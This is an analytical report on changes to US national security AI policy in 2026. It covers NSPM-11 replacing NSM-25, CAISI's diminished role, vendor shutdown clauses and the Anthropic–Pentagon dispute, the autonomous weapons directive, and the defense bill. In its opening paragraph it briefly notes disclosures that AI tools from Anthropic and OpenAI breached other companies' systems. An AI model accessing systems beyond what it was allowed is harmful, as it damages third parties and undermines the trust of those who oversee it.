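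The administration finished the framework at about the time the 60 days ran out. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported this on August 3, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Technology companies went to Washington the next day to review the draft, and Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that the center has a role in the framework, but without the text outsiders cannot tell whether the center runs tests, advises the NSA or only passes on messages from companies.

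### Less publication, less independence

CAISI became more secretive over the same months. The Commerce Department deleted its web page about the May agreements, though The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the program had been cancelled. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported on June 9 that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out EO 14409. In his letter, Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible and to have it work alongside the NSA. In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained that CAISI refused to publish findings on content manipulation by Chinese AI. Khanna (2026) asked Commerce to justify the reported block on publication.

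The halt was partial. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, says the center had stopped publishing its research. Yet NIST's list includes assessments of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on June 16, and GLM-5.3, released in August, as well as joint work with the UK institute and new draft guidance. A restriction on some model reviews fits this evidence better than a general ban.

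The center also lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, served for four days in the spring, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also serve as acting head of CAISI. The center still had no permanent director in November. The Associated Press put its annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

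In October, Reuters cited a report by The Information that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, according to a Commerce official, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center. Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might soften findings to suit the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the center more money and influence. Under NSM-25, AISI's findings also went to the White House, through the national security adviser, but the testers stayed within NIST.

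### What the contact role rests on now

From June 2025 to June 2026, CAISI's role as industry's point of contact was based on NSM-25 and Lutnick's statement. Trump revoked NSM-25 on June 5, 2026. Its replacement, NSPM-11, is not addressed to the Commerce Department and does not mention CAISI. EO 14409 gives Commerce only a right to be consulted.

The remaining basis for the role is the Commerce Department's own decision. After Trump's September 29 order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* keeps the phrase "industry's primary point of contact" and repeats Lutnick's list of duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The Action Plan's recommendations and the agreements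 with companies support the role in practice, but none of these is a presidential directive, so Commerce could end the role without Trump's signature.

The loss of NSM-25 matters most for the center's relations with other agencies. Lutnick can tell CAISI to be the industry's main contact, but he cannot make the NSA or the Energy Department treat it as one. Agencies' duty to send their test results to AISI within 30 days came from the president and ended with the memorandum. Lutnick's instructions only tell the center to coordinate with other agencies.

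Companies now have other points of contact as well. Under EO 14409, they go to the NSA, Treasury and CISA for cyber testing. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, will also reach out to AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Under a voluntary pact that company leaders signed on September 29, developers are to have outside auditors check their controls. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that developers can apparently choose the auditors themselves and need not publish the results.

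## The June 2026 memorandum that replaced it

Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026, and addressed it to 15 officials, down from 26 for NSM-25. He left out the commerce and health secretaries and the ambassador to the United Nations. The memorandum also opens with a line, absent from NSM-25, invoking the president's constitutional authority.

Section 2 of the White House text sets out four "pillars":

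- **Adoption.** Agencies must find missions where AI would help, remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and give their staff the most advanced commercial models without delay.
- **Adaptation.** They should use commercial or open-source AI from large and small suppliers, and customize or build their own where security or the mission rules that out.
- **Assurance.** AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Agencies must test it, and make sure that no company or adversary can switch it off or alter it.
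- **Accountability.** Agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out unauthorized or unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

The memorandum then sets eleven tasks with deadlines. Four were due within 90 days, by September 3, 2026, and seven within 120 days, by October 3.

### What the rescission covered

Section 3(f) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance" but names no other document. "Associated guidance" covers the Framework. NSM-25's classified annex was part of the memorandum, so it was rescinded too.

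It is less clear whether the phrase covers rules that departments wrote for themselves. If a department issued guidance on AI risk because NSM-25 required it, that guidance is "associated" with NSM-25 in the ordinary sense. But section 3(e) requires agency heads to update "all relevant policies and guidance" after the new government-wide rules come out, which suggests that Trump expected agency rules to stay in place until then. This is not conclusive, because section 3(e) would also apply to older policies unrelated to NSM-25. Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons certainly survived, since it dates from 2012 and section 3(a) requires an update to it.

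Trump's June 2026 rescission of the Framework took effect at once, but its replacement was not due for 90 days. By contrast, when Vought rescinded the civilian rules in April 2025, he replaced them in the same document, M-25-21. That memorandum did not fill the gap left in 2026 because it excludes national security systems. In the interim, agencies still had to obey the Constitution, the relevant statutes and NSPM-11's four pillars, along with older policies such as Directive 3000.09 and the intelligence agencies' ethics principles.

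If the Department of Homeland Security had started using its traveler-scoring model on a national security system on June 6, NSPM-11 would have required "rigorous" testing but did not specify the tests. Presidential directives would no longer have required the department to write an assessment, compare error rates between demographic groups, or list the model in an inventory.

### The two memoranda compared

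| Subject | NSM-25 and the Framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Chief AI Officers, governance boards, and named people responsible for high-impact decisions | Commanders, directors and agency heads |
| Testing | Realistic tests before high-impact use, with independent review where practicable; AISI and other agencies test frontier models | Testing of all AI that agencies adopt; the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence propose standard methods |
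| Civil liberties | Privacy and civil liberties officials take part in oversight; agencies check for bias | AI use must respect the Constitution and privacy law; no oversight officials assigned |
| Prohibited uses | Nine | Censorship, embedding ideological bias, unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact uses | Minimum safeguards | Not mentioned |
| Inventories | Yearly, sent to the national security adviser | None, but a later policy must include reporting requirements |
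| Whistleblowers | Protections must cover problems with AI | Not mentioned |
| International work | Strategy for spreading norms of safe and rights-respecting AI | Strategy for sharing findings about foreign AI threats with allies |
| Theft of models | Intelligence review, supply-chain study, investment screening | Partnerships with willing companies on threat intelligence, staff vetting and data center security |
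| Computing | Consider large-scale AI when planning facilities; support a national research resource | Roadmap for high-security computing facilities and an AI test range |
| Talent | Hiring, training, and faster visas for foreign experts | Special pay, training, and a reserve of outside experts; nothing on immigration |
| Vendors | Simpler purchasing, to widen competition | Several vendors, none of them able to disable or alter a system without approval |

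The biggest loss is in the prohibited uses. Some of the Framework's nine prohibitions mostly restated existing law, such as the ban on unlawful discrimination, and that law still applies. Six went further, covering inferring emotions, inferring traits such as religion from biometric data, estimating civilian casualties, deciding immigration status, circulating unlabeled AI-written intelligence, and removing humans from nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 has no equivalent of these six, so an agency may now do these things unless another law or policy prevents it. NSPM-11's ban on "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance adds little, because it covers only what other rules already forbid.

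NSPM-11 changed the international provisions. The White House's Framework had held military AI to the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States announced in November 2023. NSPM-11 does not mention the declaration. It directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI, including foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten American security or competitiveness. Other countries' AI rules, which the Biden administration had treated as a matter for diplomacy, can now also be a target for intelligence collection.

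Some of the Framework's safeguards could return through section 3(c), which orders the Committee on National Security Systems and OMB to write a governance policy for AI in these systems. The policy must be as consistent as appropriate with civilian rules such as M-25-21. NSM-25 had set the same condition for the Framework. If the committee and OMB follow M-25-21 closely, they will bring back the high-impact category, testing before use and Chief AI Officers. They would not bring back the prohibitions, because M-25-21 has no list of banned uses. They could also cite M-25-21 as a reason to apply looser rules to the intelligence agencies, which Vought exempted from its minimum safeguards.

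The choice of authors may also affect the result. A committee of deputies at the National Security Council controlled changes to the Framework. The Committee on National Security Systems deals mainly with cybersecurity. Trump re-established that committee a week after NSPM-11, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) includes among its objectives setting baseline cybersecurity requirements and holding system owners to them.

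### The vendor clauses and the Anthropic dispute

The assurance pillar adds a requirement that was not in NSM-25. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary has the capability to prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. A company that runs a model on its own servers can always switch it off, so barring the capability itself, as well as its use, favors models installed on computers that the government controls.

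Section 3(b) of NSPM-11 requires the defense secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of other agencies with national security systems to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. They may terminate for default, which treats the company as having failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency may keep a company on for up to a year if national security requires it, but the agency's head must personally report the exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. The Framework's waivers, by contrast, excused agencies from safeguards.

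These clauses came out of a dispute with Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Anthropic refused to drop its contract's limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. The report adds that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model in such weapons.

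The dispute was in federal court by September 2026, according to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026). Many federal agencies continued to use Claude in some capacity, and Klare thought the two sides might still settle.

The dispute explains why Trump wanted the clauses, but commentators have overstated their scope. Klare, for example, describes a mandate to terminate any AI program with "unauthorized corporate provisions". Section 3(b) requires a repeated pattern of conduct, so one refusal during negotiations should not be enough. NSPM-11 also does not require vendors to accept any lawful use. An agency could argue that a model trained to refuse certain military requests allows its maker to "prevent use", but that would stretch a clause that seems aimed at remote shutdowns and unapproved changes.

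### Did NSM-25 impose ideology and create dependence?

The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 calls NSM-25 an outdated document that burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and "fostered dangerous single-vendor dependencies". It cites no provision of NSM-25 to support either charge.

The first charge presumably refers to the rules on bias and discrimination. These rules created work for agencies, and someone who regards any attention to group disparities as ideological will find examples. But the Framework prohibited only *unlawful* disadvantage, and checking whether a model makes more errors about one group than another is partly a test of accuracy. Nothing in the public text required a model to express a political view. NSPM-11, by contrast, explicitly bans "ideological bias" but doesn't define it. Because section 3(b) enforces all four pillars, an agency might try to end a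 contract over a model's perceived politics.

The charge about vendors is weaker still, because the public text of NSM-25 is evidence against it. Section 4.1(e) of the White House memorandum called for the working group on buying AI to propose rule changes that would give the government access to a wide range of AI systems and keep the market competitive. ExecutiveGov's *White House Releases National Security Memorandum on AI* also reported that the memorandum aimed to work with nontraditional vendors. The fact sheet itself presents as an achievement the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks. NSM-25 was still in force then and did not prevent them. The Pentagon may well have relied too heavily on one supplier, but that would show at most that NSM-25's purchasing reforms had failed or that nobody had carried them out.

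### How experts read the change

Some people who wanted more safeguards praised NSPM-11. Rocco gave Americans for Responsible Innovation's favorable reaction in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

Two former officials, Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, assessed the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at Biden's Pentagon, sees "more continuity than change". His main example is human accountability, with responsibility running from the president down to the soldier. The texts support this, since the Framework also called for a responsible human chain of command in military operations. Both presidents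 also wanted faster adoption, more computing power and better-trained staff.

EPIC reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). EPIC objects that NSPM-11 directs agencies to respect rights but barely explains how, and offers nothing to replace the Framework. EPIC is right about the safeguards, and Horowitz's summary is too generous. A commander can be accountable under both memoranda, but NSM-25 also provided a list of prohibited uses and a set of required tests. Horowitz could still prove right if the policy under section 3(c) restores most of those prohibitions and tests. Horowitz also doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI.

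EPIC also objects to NSPM-11's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because the Constitution protects noncitizens too. The wording cannot take those protections away, and another sentence in the same pillar refers to the Constitution without that limit. But the wording could still lead officials to pay less attention to the rights of noncitizens such as permanent residents.

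Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argues that Trump moved assurance in-house. He says Biden sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary tests, while under NSPM-11 the national security agencies write their own methods and put assurance into contracts. The emphasis did change, but NSM-25 had already assigned classified testing to the NSA and the Energy Department, and AISI never decided whether a model was fit for an agency's own use. Nguyen also says the agencies will build independent evaluation. NSPM-11 does not require it, whereas the Framework called for reviewers who had not helped build the system.

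The June memorandum, NSPM-11, removed more specific limits on the agencies that use AI than it added, and its toughest new restraints fall on companies. Klare sees the administration becoming more cautious, and points to the memorandum's testing requirement as a departure from the administration's earlier guidance. But Klare overlooks M-25-21, which had required civilian agencies to test high-impact AI more than a year before. Klare has a better case on tone, since EO 14179 and the AI Action Plan had treated restraint mainly as an obstacle.

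### What agencies have delivered

The update to the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) attracted the most attention. The directive sets out how the department develops and uses autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and requires senior officials to review certain weapons. NSPM-11 ordered an update by September 3 and annual reviews after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle.

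CSIS wanted a broader definition that would treat the software linking sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, called for a more limited update of the definitions. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worried about the 90-day deadline. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake, and warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases and airspace if accidents occurred.

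The directive allows autonomous weapons, subject to review, and defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It therefore does not require a human operator to be "in the loop", although a Pentagon official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that one always has been under the directive. The update could tighten or loosen the directive's vaguer standard of "appropriate" judgment.

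The Pentagon had not published an updated directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The 2023 version was cleared for public release, which suggests that the Pentagon is late. For now the task has lapsed, in the sense used for NSM-25's tasks, and the 2023 text remains the public rule. Hegseth has announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo sets dates for choosing the command's leader and starting operations. Vincent's account does not mention the weapons directive.

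Less is known about the other ten tasks:

- The governance policy under section 3(c), due September 3, matters most for the safeguards, and it is unclear whether its authors have issued it. NSPM-11 does not require them to publish it. The committee's rules under NSPM-12 provide for sharing its guidance with the agencies that use national security systems, which need not include the public.
- The classified annex was due the same day. Officials could have finished it on time without outsiders knowing.
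- The computing roadmap, also due September 3, has no publication requirement either.
- Two of the tasks due October 3 should eventually produce public documents. The joint strategy on AI risk and the standard testing methods both go to White House officials for review "prior to publication", although agencies need publish the testing methods only "where appropriate".
- The other five tasks due that day are new purchasing procedures, security partnerships with companies, exchanges of data and models between agencies, the reserve of outside experts, and the training curriculum. It is unclear how far agencies have got with any of them.

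### Congress and the 2027 defense bill

Congress could give some of these rules a firmer basis than a memorandum. On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense authorization bill that would write the directive's review process into law. According to Liang, the bill would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that failures and near misses be kept in a central record. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, though the department proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds that year.

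The Senate draft would also partly restore two of the Framework's prohibitions. It would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Framework's rule also covered actions critical to informing the president's decision. NOTUS reports that the draft would forbid the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. These limits would apply to the military, while the Framework also covered civilian agencies with national security systems.

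The House committee's version tells the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates its directive, but leaves more of the details to the department. Neither version appears to have become law. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists committee and floor documents for the House bill but no final compromise, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a November summary, still cites the authorization by its Senate bill number.
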